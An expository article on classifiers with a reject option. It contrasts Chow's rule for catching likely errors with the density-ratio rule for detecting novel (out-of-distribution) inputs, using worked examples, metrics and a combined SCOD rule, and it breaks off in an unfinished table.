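# Rejecting likely errors and rejecting novel inputs: two tasks with different optimal scores

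## Two reasons for a classifier to withhold an answer

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier labels every input, but engineers often add a reject option, which lets the program withhold a label and pass the case to a person or a second measurement. The question of when to reject an input arose in the 1950s with machines for reading printed characters, and it now comes up wherever a wrong label has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or product inspection.

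*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Such a classifier should label a sharp portrait of a cat, but it should withhold its answer, for different reasons, on two other pictures: one of a furry animal at dusk, half behind a fence, that could be either a cat or a dog, and one of an aeroplane. The animal belongs to one of the two classes, but the picture doesn't show which, so a guess would be wrong nearly half the time. A better photograph would resolve the ambiguity. The aeroplane belongs to neither class, so any guess would be wrong however good the photograph.

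### From class scores to a decision

The posterior is the true probability of each known class (each class in the training data) given the input. It is unknown, so a neural network estimates it. The network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. For example, logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog become roughly 0.95 and 0.05. The outputs sum to one whatever the picture shows, so even for the aeroplane, the probabilities of cat and dog add up to one.

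A confidence score is any number that should be high where the classifier should answer and low where it should not. A rejector is the rule that decides whether to give or withhold each answer. It can compare the score with a cut-off, called a threshold, or it can be a separate function trained alongside the classifier. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes both designs and cites earlier work in which a threshold could outperform a trained rejector when there were more than two classes.

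Five scores recur in the literature:

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax output, the network's own estimate of its chance of being right.
- The maximum logit is the largest class score before the softmax.
- The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits (some papers flip its sign), a smoothed version of the maximum logit.
- The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the network's internal representation of the input to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction.
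- The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from that representation to the closest training examples.

For the two distances, a large value means low confidence. Two inputs can have the same MSP but different maximum logits. Suppose the aeroplane produces logits of 1 and −2. The gap between them is 3, the same as for the cat portrait with its 4 and 1, so MSP is 0.95 for both pictures. The maximum logit is 4 for the cat and 1 for the aeroplane. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which may carry information about whether the input resembles anything in the training data.

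### Which inputs each task separates

A known input is a test input from the training distribution, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. A novel input, called out-of-distribution (OOD) in the literature, comes from some other distribution, typically from a class absent in training. Test inputs therefore fall into three groups: known and correctly labelled, known and wrongly labelled, and novel. The two tasks differ in which of these groups the classifier should reject.

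| Task | Inputs to keep | Inputs to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | known, correctly labelled | known, wrongly labelled |
| Novelty detection | all known inputs, right or wrong | novel |
| Open-set recognition | all known inputs, each with its correct label | novel |
| SCOD | known, correctly labelled | known but wrongly labelled, and novel |

SCOD stands for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection. Selective classification alone uses the same two groups as misclassification detection, but it measures errors among the answers given, so a more accurate classifier does better even if its confidence score ranks inputs no better.

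The tasks in this table differ in how they treat known inputs that the classifier mislabels. The rejector should reject these inputs in misclassification detection and SCOD, but accept them in novelty detection. For example, if the classifier calls a blurred photograph of a dog a cat, accepting the photograph is a success in novelty detection and a failure in misclassification detection.

Narasimhan and colleagues write the tasks as optimisation problems, and the difference shows at once in the symbols. Let $h(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives, let $r(x)=1$ mean rejection, and let $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$ be the distributions of known and novel inputs. Selective classification minimises

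$$P_{in}(y \neq h(x),\ r(x)=0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{in}(r(x)=1) \le b,$$

that is, the errors that slip through, given a budget $b$ for rejections. Novelty detection minimises

$$P_{out}(r(x)=0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{in}(r(x)=1) \le b.$$

The true label $y$ and the classifier $h$ appear nowhere in this second problem. A detector could solve it perfectly with no classifier attached. SCOD adds the two kinds of failure together, with a weight $c$ between 0 and 1 that the user chooses:

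$$(1-c)\, P_{in}(y \neq h(x),\ r(x)=0) + c\, P_{out}(r(x)=0),$$

and here the budget applies to the whole mixture of known and novel inputs. Since the objectives differ, it should be no surprise that the best score for catching errors is not the best score for catching novelty.

The line between known and novel inputs is less clear in practice than in the notation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears. A photograph of a house number is novel by any standard, and so is one of a meerkat, although the meerkat looks more like the classifier's usual inputs. It is harder to say whether an ape of a breed missing from the training photographs counts as novel. It comes from a different distribution, but "ape" is still the right answer and the classifier may well give it, so a novel input need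 not cause an error.

### Measuring how well a score does

Seven invented test pictures for the cat-and-dog classifier are enough to show how the usual metrics work.

| Picture | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat portrait | known, correct | 0.95 |
| Dog on a lawn | known, correct | 0.90 |
| Aeroplane | novel | 0.85 |
| Long-haired dog, labelled "cat" | known, wrong | 0.80 |
| Sleeping cat | known, correct | 0.60 |
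| Animal behind a fence, labelled wrongly | known, wrong | 0.55 |
| Teapot | novel | 0.52 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For misclassification detection, the groups are the three correct answers and the two wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. For novelty detection, the groups are the five known pictures and the two novel ones. The known picture has the higher score in seven of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 70%. A score's AUROC on one task does not determine its AUROC on the other.

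The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is measured at a single threshold, set so that 95% of known inputs pass. The rate is the share of novel inputs that also pass. If 95 of 100 known pictures and 20 of 50 novel ones pass, the rate is 40%. Some papers reverse the convention. Narasimhan and colleagues, for example, define a false positive as a known input that the detector flags as novel.

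The risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the inputs that the classifier answers, against coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers. Take the five known pictures in order of score. The risk is 0 after one or two answers. Adding the long-haired dog, an error, raises it to 1/3. Four answers give 1/4, and all five give 2/5. AURC, the area under this curve, is the average risk over all thresholds, here about 0.20, and lower is better. The best possible ordering would put both errors last and score 0.13. AURC cannot reach zero while the classifier makes mistakes, so it measures the classifier and the confidence score together. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for this reason. If an answer to a novel picture also counts as an error, as it does in SCOD, the average over all seven pictures is about 0.33.

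### From character readers to neural networks

The earliest theory of rejection dealt only with ambiguous inputs. C. K. Chow developed it in two papers, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The 1957 paper concerns machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on business documents such as cheques, where worn printing and electrical noise can make one character resemble another. Chow let the designer set a penalty for each kind of mistake, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine, and a smaller penalty for rejection. The 1970 paper states what is now called Chow's rule. If a correct answer has no penalty and an error has a penalty of 1, the classifier should reject whenever the largest posterior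 probability is below one minus the penalty for rejection. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

Rejection also suppresses some answers that would have been correct. In one of Chow's examples, two classes are equally common. Measurements from one are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those from the other between 0.5 and 2.5, so only the range from 0.5 to 1 is ambiguous. A machine that always answers errs on 1/8 of all inputs. Rejecting every input in the ambiguous range eliminates these errors, but it means rejecting 3/8 of all inputs, two thirds of which the machine would have classified correctly. Chow's curve of errors against rejections is a forerunner of the risk-coverage curve, though he measured errors as a share of all inputs, while the risk-coverage curve measures them as a share of the answers given.

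A measurement of 7 could come from neither class in this example. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers both exclude such inputs at the start by removing any region where every known class has zero density. That is a reasonable assumption for a machine that reads a controlled set of printed characters, but it means that the original theory does not cover inputs from outside the known classes.

In *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes* (1993), Dubuisson and Masson added distance rejection, for an input far from all known classes, and distinguished it from ambiguity rejection, for an input between known classes. Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem of distant inputs its modern form in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They argued that a recogniser in use will encounter classes absent from its training, and that its design should penalise it for assigning known classes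 to regions far from any training example.

Work on deep networks brought the two problems back together. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a single score, MSP, as the baseline for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls MSP a baseline that is still hard to beat. MSP was appealing partly because it requires no retraining and no examples of novel inputs. As *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) points out, nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier might meet.

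Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images and text and measured how well MSP ranked correct answers above errors and known inputs above novel ones. Some of their results, as AUROC in per cent:

| Training data | Correct answers against errors | Known against novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97 | 85 (typeface characters) |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93 | 95 (photographs of scenes) |
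| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87 | 91 (photographs of scenes) |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 subjects | 89 | 75 (posts on 5 other subjects) |
| *Wall Street Journal* text, parts of speech | 96 | 80 (tweets), 61 (weblogs) |

The text results suggest that detecting errors and detecting novel inputs are separate problems, even though the two columns nearly agree on the photographs. The part-of-speech tagger's MSP is very good at detecting the tagger's mistakes but barely separates weblogs from newswire. The authors attribute the poor separation to how similar the two are in style.

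MSP works here as a ranking, not as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it got wrong. Detection works only because correct answers score even higher. The noise result contradicts the usual intuition, repeated in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024), that a novel input produces a roughly even spread over the known classes.

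Their paper is also ambiguous about which inputs form the known group. The general description of the method uses correctly classified test inputs, but the image experiments use all test inputs. The first choice leaves the classifier's errors out of the comparison, whereas under the second, MSP must rank them above the novel inputs. The difference matters for the 100-class photographs, because the classifier errs on 21% of that test set.

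Hendrycks and Gimpel's most telling experiment tested speech networks on noisy recordings. Background noise more than doubled the transcription errors of one recogniser, a recurrent network, and MSP separated noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of 98 to 100%. In a simpler network that labelled short slices of sound, the same kinds of noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and MSP's AUROC was only 68 to 94%. This contrast is suggestive at most, because the two networks differ in design and in what they output. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also added a component to the simpler network and trained it to tell clean sound from artificially distorted sound. It reached an AUROC of 95 to 100% on background noises absent from its training. The noise was therefore easy to detect, and MSP detected it less well because the network was still about as accurate as before.

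## The best score for each task, derived

In the speech experiments, MSP may have detected noise badly partly because the network's probability estimates were poor. But even a classifier that outputs the true posteriors needs one score to find its likely errors and another to find novel inputs. A short calculation gives each score.

### Chow's rule: the cost of answering against the cost of rejecting

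Take Chow's penalties: 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection. (Here $c$ is a cost, not the weight in the SCOD objective.) At an input $x$, the answer $y$ is wrong with probability $1-P_{in}(y \mid x)$, and this is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the class with the largest posterior, and the classifier should reject when even that answer costs more than a rejection:

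$$1-\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x) > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \max_y P_{in}(y \mid x) < 1-c.$$

This is Chow's rule. The total cost is an average over inputs, and the choice at one input does not restrict the choice at any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost at each input minimizes the total. With $c=0.2$, an input with a largest posterior of 0.7 has an expected cost of 0.3 if the classifier answers and 0.2 if it rejects, so it should reject.

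With $K$ classes the largest posterior is never below $1/K$, so the classifier never rejects if the rejection cost $c$ is above $1-1/K$. For two classes this limit is 0.5. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep $c$ below 0.5 for any number of classes, so that the classifier never gives an answer that is more likely wrong than right. They also point out that the rule depends only on whether the largest posterior is above $1-c$. With $c=0.2$, a posterior of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. AUROC and AURC are more demanding because they test the order of the inputs at every threshold.

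Selective classification limits the number of rejections instead of setting a penalty for each one, so each rejection leaves fewer for other inputs. The best rule still rejects inputs in order of their largest posterior, lowest first, until it reaches the limit. To see why, suppose a rule answers an input whose largest posterior is 0.6 and rejects an equally common one whose largest posterior is 0.8. Swapping the two decisions leaves the number of rejections unchanged and lowers the chance of an error on the answered input from 0.4 to 0.2.

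*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a more general version, in which answering an input brings a reward $r(x)$ and an expected loss $l(x)$, and the user caps the total loss. The best rule accepts the inputs with the smallest $l(x)/r(x)$. If every answer has the same reward and every error has a loss of 1, this rule again ranks inputs by their largest posterior.

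### The density-ratio rule

Novelty detection involves no labels, and its best score comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, state it in terms of an acceptance region, here the set of inputs that the detector lets through. Let $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ be the densities of known and novel inputs. The best region is

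$$A^* = \left\{x : \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} \ge \gamma \right\},$$

with $\gamma$ set so that the detector rejects exactly the permitted share of known inputs. No other region that rejects the same share of known inputs lets through fewer novel ones. A detector should therefore reject the inputs with the lowest density ratio.

To see why, we can compare $A^*$ with any rival region that rejects the same share of known inputs. The part only in $A^*$ and the part only in the rival hold equal shares of the known inputs, because the totals match. In the part only in $A^*$, the ratio is at least $\gamma$, so the share of novel inputs is at most $1/\gamma$ times the share of known ones. In the part only in the rival, the ratio is below $\gamma$, so the share of novel inputs is larger than that. For example, if two regions each hold 3% of the known inputs, but one holds 1% of the novel inputs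 and the other 12%, the detector should accept the first and reject the second.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, reach the same rule without a budget. They count both kinds of mistake, rejected known inputs and accepted novel ones, in the proportions in which the inputs arrive. If a share $\pi$ of test inputs is known, rejecting at $x$ loses $\pi\, p_{in}(x)$ and accepting loses $(1-\pi)\, p_{out}(x)$. The detector should reject when

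$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one test input in ten is novel, the threshold is 1/9, so the detector rejects only where novel inputs are more than nine times as dense as known ones. If half are novel, the threshold is 1. The proportion of novel inputs changes how many inputs the detector rejects, but not how it ranks them.

### What the derivations assume

This form of Chow's rule requires 0-1 loss, which counts every error equally. For other losses, the best score is the expected loss. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss of the classifier's output under the true posterior reaches $c$. The choice of loss can change the order in which inputs are rejected. Log loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class,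 so a classifier with exact posteriors has an expected log loss equal to their entropy. Suppose the posteriors are (0.5, 0.5, 0) at one input and (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) at another. The second input has a lower error probability than the first (0.45 against 0.5) but a higher expected log loss (1.00 against 0.69).

The density-ratio rule needs a distribution of novel inputs, $p_{out}$. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) notes that the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to a choice between two completely specified distributions. In novelty detection, we have access only to the distribution of known inputs, and only through samples. Without a specified $p_{out}$, there is no single best novelty score, because each kind of novelty has its own.

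One way to fill the gap is to collect or invent examples of novel inputs and train a second classifier to tell them from known ones. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* explains that training with a suitable loss approximates an increasing function of the density ratio, which ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel's added speech component worked this way, but the theoretical guarantee covers only the kind of novelty in the training examples.

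Another way is to treat novel inputs as uniform over some region. The denominator is then constant, so the density ratio ranks inputs by $p_{in}$ alone. A detector that rejects low-density inputs therefore relies on an assumption about novelty, even if it uses no novel examples. This assumption depends on the scale of measurement. Switching a measurement to a logarithmic scale multiplies each density by a factor that varies from point to point, which can change which input has the lowest density. The factor cancels in the ratio if both densities are converted, but the distribution of novel inputs is then no longer uniform.

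Zhu and colleagues assume that known and novel inputs occupy separate parts of the input space. If they do, a perfect detector exists in principle, and the remaining difficulty is finding it from the available data. When the distributions overlap, as in the examples below, even the best detector makes mistakes.

### Two likelihood-ratio tests

Both rules are likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. The density-ratio rule tests "known" against "novel". Heng and Soh write selective classification as a test of "the classifier is correct" against "the classifier is wrong", with the score

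$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{correct})}{p(x \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

This looks as if it depended on how common the input is, but it doesn't. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer at $x$ is right, and $a$ its overall accuracy on known inputs. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,q(x)}{a}, \qquad p(x \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{p_{in}(x)\,(1-q(x))}{1-a}.$$

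On division the input density cancels:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{correct})}{p(x \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} \cdot \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The last factor is the same for all inputs, so the score ranks them by $q(x)$ alone. If a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and a 95% chance of being right on some input, the ratio there is 19/9, or about 2.1, however often such inputs occur. For a classifier that always picks the most probable class, $q(x)$ is the largest posterior, and the test is Chow's rule.

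Bayes' rule can also rewrite the ratio for novelty detection, as the odds that the input is known, times a constant:

$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{known} \mid x)}{P(\text{novel} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Here the densities do not drop out, because the odds depend on both of them. The posteriors over known classes do not determine these odds, since they are the probabilities of cat and dog assuming the input is one of the two.

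Heng and Soh put every wrong answer in the "wrong" group, including answers to inputs from a shifted distribution. If the test data contain novel classes, every answer to a novel input is wrong, so $q(x)$ becomes the probability that the input is known and the answer is right. The density ratio then re-enters through $q(x)$, and the task becomes SCOD, whose combined rule needs both quantities.

### Chow's rule written as a density ratio

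A paper can derive Chow's rule from a density ratio without detecting novelty at all. Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, start from a trained classifier and look for an "idealized" distribution of inputs on which it would do well. The distribution must keep the classifier's average loss low, and it pays a penalty for moving away from the real data. The rejector divides the idealized density by the real one and rejects inputs for which the result is small. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, as the penalty, the ratio is

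$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{L(x)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $L(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss at $x$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the idealized density integrate to 1.

For example, a classifier might err with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 on three equally common inputs. With 0-1 loss and $\lambda=1$, the ratios are 0.75, 1.02 and 1.23, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects only the first input. Making that input rarer would change $Z$, which would scale all three ratios by the same factor and preserve their order. The ratio always decreases as the expected loss increases, so Soen and colleagues recover Chow's rule when the classifier is optimal. Soen restates the equivalence for a fixed classifier that need not be optimal. Neither paper includes a distribution of novel inputs.

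Heng and Soh's scores show how nearest-neighbour distances can serve either task. A short distance to the nearest neighbour indicates a high density of known inputs. Heng and Soh instead measure two distances, one to the training examples that the classifier labels correctly and one to those it labels wrongly, and subtract their logarithms. With enough data, the difference ranks inputs by $p(x \mid \text{correct})/p(x \mid \text{wrong})$. An input far from all training examples has two large distances, which may largely offset each other, whereas the usual nearest-neighbour score would reject it. However, the method needs training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and Zhu and colleagues point out that deep networks often leave few of these because they fit their training data almost perfectly.

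### When the classifier is imperfect

Real classifiers do not always choose the most probable class, so the best score for finding a classifier's errors is the true probability that its own answer is right, $P_{in}(h(x) \mid x)$. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" with an MSP of 0.9, but the true posteriors are 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog. A rejector for this network should use 0.3. The largest posterior, 0.7, would be the right score for a classifier that answered "dog", and the MSP of 0.9 overestimates the network's chance of being right.

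Heng and Soh prove that MSP is optimal for selective classification if it equals the probability of a correct answer at every input. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since any increasing function of that probability ranks the inputs in the same order. It is also stricter than the usual meaning of calibration. Under the common definition, which Zhu and colleagues describe, a classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. A classifier with 80% accuracy that reports 0.8 for every input meets this definition, but its confidence cannot separate errors from correct answers, so its AUROC is 50%.

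The example also shows why a well-calibrated classifier can still be poor at misclassification detection. Inputs with the same confidence can have very different chances of a correct answer, and calibration only requires the average of those chances to equal the confidence. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting loss of information the grouping loss. The ranking improves only if the classifier gives these inputs different scores.

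### An example in which the two orders conflict

Let the known inputs be single numbers from two equally common classes. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and class B one with mean 2 and the same spread. Novel inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, so their density is 0.05 throughout. The posterior of class B is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, and the larger of the two posteriors is

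$$\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4|x|}}.$$

It is lowest at 0, where the classes meet, and rises with the distance from 0.

| Input $x$ | Largest posterior | Density of known inputs | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.200 | 3.99 |
| 6 | almost 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0013 |

Chow's rule rejects $x=0$ first of the three, and the density-ratio rule rejects $x=6$ first. An input at 6 is four standard deviations from the centre of class B, so known inputs rarely fall there. But it is eight standard deviations from the centre of class A, so class B's density there is about 26 billion times class A's. The posterior depends only on how the known classes compare with each other, so class B's posterior at 6 is close to 1.

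Each rule now rejects 5% of the known inputs. The classifier answers B for positive numbers and A for negative ones. When it answers every input, it is wrong on 2.3% of the known ones.

| Rule | Inputs rejected | Share of errors removed | Share of novel inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | between −0.43 and 0.43 | 66% | 4% |
| Density ratio | below −3.65 or above 3.65 | almost none | 64% |

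Chow's rule does slightly worse here at catching novel inputs than rejecting 5% of inputs at random. Over all thresholds, the largest posterior has an AUROC of about 96% for separating correct answers from errors, but only about 20% for separating known from novel inputs, which is far below chance. The density ratio reaches about 84% on the novelty task, and by the lemma no other score does better. The posteriors here are exact, so more training data or a better network could not improve MSP.

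Zhu and colleagues give a similar example with two normal classes and novel inputs in the middle and on both outer sides. They explain that MSP is a reasonable common baseline because the two rules reject overlapping regions in the middle. On the outer sides, MSP is high and fails to detect the novel inputs. The density-ratio rule's rejection of the middle depends on the distance between the classes. When the means are −4 and 4 instead of −2 and 2, the density ratio at 0 falls from 1.08 to 0.0027, and the rule rejects the gap between the classes early too.

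The maximum logit does not necessarily solve the problem. A network with logits of $-2x$ for class A and $2x$ for class B outputs the exact posteriors, but its maximum logit is $2|x|$, which ranks inputs in the same order as MSP and so fails in the same way. Adding any function of $x$ to both logits leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. One such function turns the logits into the logarithms of half of each class's density, and the energy score into the logarithm of $p_{in}$, the ideal novelty score for uniform novel inputs. Training on class labels through the softmax does not favor either network, because the loss depends only on the differences between logits.

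### When one score serves both tasks

Keep the same two known classes, but let novel inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that they gather between the classes. The density ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} = e^{-2}\cosh(2x).$$

The hyperbolic cosine, $\cosh(2x) = (e^{2x}+e^{-2x})/2$, is smallest at 0 and grows in both directions. The ratio is 0.14 at $x = 0$, 3.7 at $x = 2$ and about 11,000 at $x = 6$. Both the ratio and the largest posterior rise with $|x|$, so the two rules reject inputs in the same order, and MSP is optimal for both tasks. The region that Chow's rule rejects with a 5% budget still removes 66% of the errors, but it now catches 33% of the novel inputs instead of 4%. MSP's AUROC for novelty detection rises from about 20% to about 86%, although the classifier and its outputs have not changed.

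The general condition is that the density ratio must be an increasing function $g$ of the largest posterior:

$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} = g\left(\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x)\right).$$

The top posterior and the density ratio rank inputs the same way only if inputs with larger top posteriors always have higher density ratios and inputs with equal top posteriors have equal ratios. This condition fails when novel inputs are uniformly distributed, because the top posterior rises from $x=2$ to $x=6$ while the density ratio falls.

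A small shift in the novel inputs makes MSP suboptimal for novelty detection. If their mean is 1 instead of 0, the inputs −2 and 2 still have the same largest posterior, but the density ratio is about 45 at −2 and 0.82 at 2. MSP may still do well, since many novel inputs remain between the classes. In general, MSP works for novelty detection to the extent that novel inputs fall where the known classes are hard to tell apart, which depends on the novel inputs as much as on the classifier.

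The two rules can also rank inputs in exactly opposite orders. In an illustration by Narasimhan and colleagues, the known inputs form a single bell curve, and the two classes meet at its centre, so the most typical inputs are also the most ambiguous. As an input moves away from the centre, its density falls and its largest posterior rises. The two rankings are therefore reversed if novel inputs are spread evenly over a wide range.

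### The missing class in open-set recognition

Narasimhan and colleagues analyse open-set recognition with a single unseen class, $u$. Let $P_{te}$ be the distribution of test inputs, including those from $u$. A classifier trained without the unseen class can at best learn the probabilities of the known classes given that one of them is correct:

$$P_{in}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{te}(y \mid x)}{1-P_{te}(u \mid x)}.$$

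Dividing by the total probability of the known classes makes their probabilities sum to one again, but it also erases the probability of the unseen class. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier also meets foxes, and two blurred pictures have these true probabilities:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The second picture is almost certainly a fox and the first almost certainly isn't, but a perfectly trained classifier gives both an MSP of 0.5, and no function of its softmax outputs can distinguish them.

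For novelty detection, Narasimhan and colleagues show that the optimal rule rejects when $P_{te}(u \mid x)$ exceeds a threshold $t^*$. This is equivalent to the density-ratio rule, because the odds of the unseen class equal a constant times the inverse of the density ratio. The threshold depends on how common the unseen class is and on the relative penalties for rejecting a known input and accepting a novel one. If the penalties are equal and half the test inputs are foxes, $t^*$ is 0.5, and the detector should reject the second picture and keep the first.

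They also prove that for any MSP threshold, there are class probabilities for which MSP disagrees with the optimal rule. The proof makes the known classes equally probable at every input. With $L$ classes in all, MSP is then $1/(L-1)$ everywhere. If the MSP threshold is at or below that value, MSP accepts everything, and the proof makes the unseen class nearly certain. If the threshold is higher, MSP rejects everything, and the proof makes the unseen class nearly impossible. (One example in the 2023 text prints the inequality for MSP the wrong way round. The lemma defines it as here: MSP rejects when the score is below the threshold.)

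This construction is a weaker objection to MSP than it seems, because it gives every input the same probability of belonging to the unseen class. Known and novel inputs therefore have the same distribution, and no score could separate them. The proof also holds $t^*$ fixed while changing how common the unseen class is, although $t^*$ depends on that frequency.

The two blurred pictures are a stronger example. Suppose half of all test inputs resemble the first picture and half resemble the second. Then 90% of known inputs resemble the first, and 90% of novel inputs resemble the second. A detector that rejects inputs resembling the second picture catches 90% of the foxes but also rejects 10% of the cats and dogs, so its AUROC is 90%. MSP gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 50%.

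Narasimhan and colleagues go further and describe the optimal rule as the "precise opposite" of MSP, because it can take the form

$$\text{reject when} \quad \max_{y \neq u} P_{in}(y \mid x) \ge \frac{1}{1-t^*}\,\max_{y \neq u} P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

The left side is MSP, and the rule does reject when MSP is high relative to the right side. But the right side changes from input to input. Both sides contain the probability of the leading known class, and once it cancels, the inequality only compares $P_{te}(u \mid x)$ with $t^*$. With $t^*=0.5$, the threshold for MSP is twice the true probability of the leading known class:

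| Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP | Threshold for MSP | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.80 | keep |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | keep |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | reject |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | reject |

The optimal rule keeps one picture with a high MSP and rejects another. It also keeps one of the two pictures with an MSP of 0.5 and rejects the other. A detector that did the opposite of MSP would reject the clear cat in the first row before anything else. The derivation supports only the weaker conclusion that MSP by itself does not determine whether an input is novel.

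In some cases, a high MSP can still go with novelty. Narasimhan and colleagues simulate three known classes and one unseen class, each a round Gaussian cloud, and the unseen class gets clearly higher MSPs than the known ones. Its maximum logits also tend to be higher. This happens because of where the clouds lie. The unseen class must fall mostly where one known class is far more probable than the other two, as inputs near 6 do in the example with two normal classes. If it had fallen in the middle of the three known classes, its MSPs would have been low.

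## One rule for both kinds of rejection, and tests of it

The two single-task scores can rank inputs in opposite orders, so using only one reduces performance on the other task. The best rule for SCOD uses a weighted sum of both scores.

### Three costs and one threshold

The SCOD objective limits the share of inputs that the classifier may reject. Narasimhan and colleagues show that if the densities and posteriors vary continuously with the input, this problem is equivalent to minimising a total cost with no limit on rejections:

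$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\,P_{in}(y \neq h(x),\ r(x)=0) + c_{in}\,P_{in}(r(x)=1) + c_{out}\,P_{out}(r(x)=0).$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the penalty for rejecting a known input, $c_{out}$ is the penalty for answering a novel one, and $1-c_{in}-c_{out}$ is the penalty for answering a known input incorrectly.

As with Chow's rule, we can compare costs input by input. Rejecting at $x$ adds $c_{in}\,p_{in}(x)$ to the total. Giving the answer $y$ adds

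$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\,p_{in}(x)\,\bigl(1-P_{in}(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{out}\,p_{out}(x).$$

The cheapest answer is the class with the largest posterior. Dividing both costs by $p_{in}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\Bigl(1-\max_y P_{in}(y \mid x)\Bigr) + c_{out}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > c_{in}.$$

The first term is the weighted chance of an error. The second is the inverse of the density ratio, so it is large where novel inputs are dense relative to known ones. Where known inputs have zero density, the classifier should always reject.

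Both single-task rules are special cases. If answering a novel input carries no penalty, then $c_{out}=0$ and the rule becomes Chow's, with a rejection cost of $c_{in}/(1-c_{in})$. For example, $c_{in}=1/6$ gives the rejection cost of 0.2 used earlier. If $c_{in}+c_{out}=1$, errors on known inputs carry no penalty, so the first term disappears and only the density ratio matters.

In the example with two normal classes and uniform novel inputs, let $c_{in}=c_{out}=0.1$, so that an error costs 0.8. The three points then give:

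| Input $x$ | Error term | Novelty term | Sum | Decision (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
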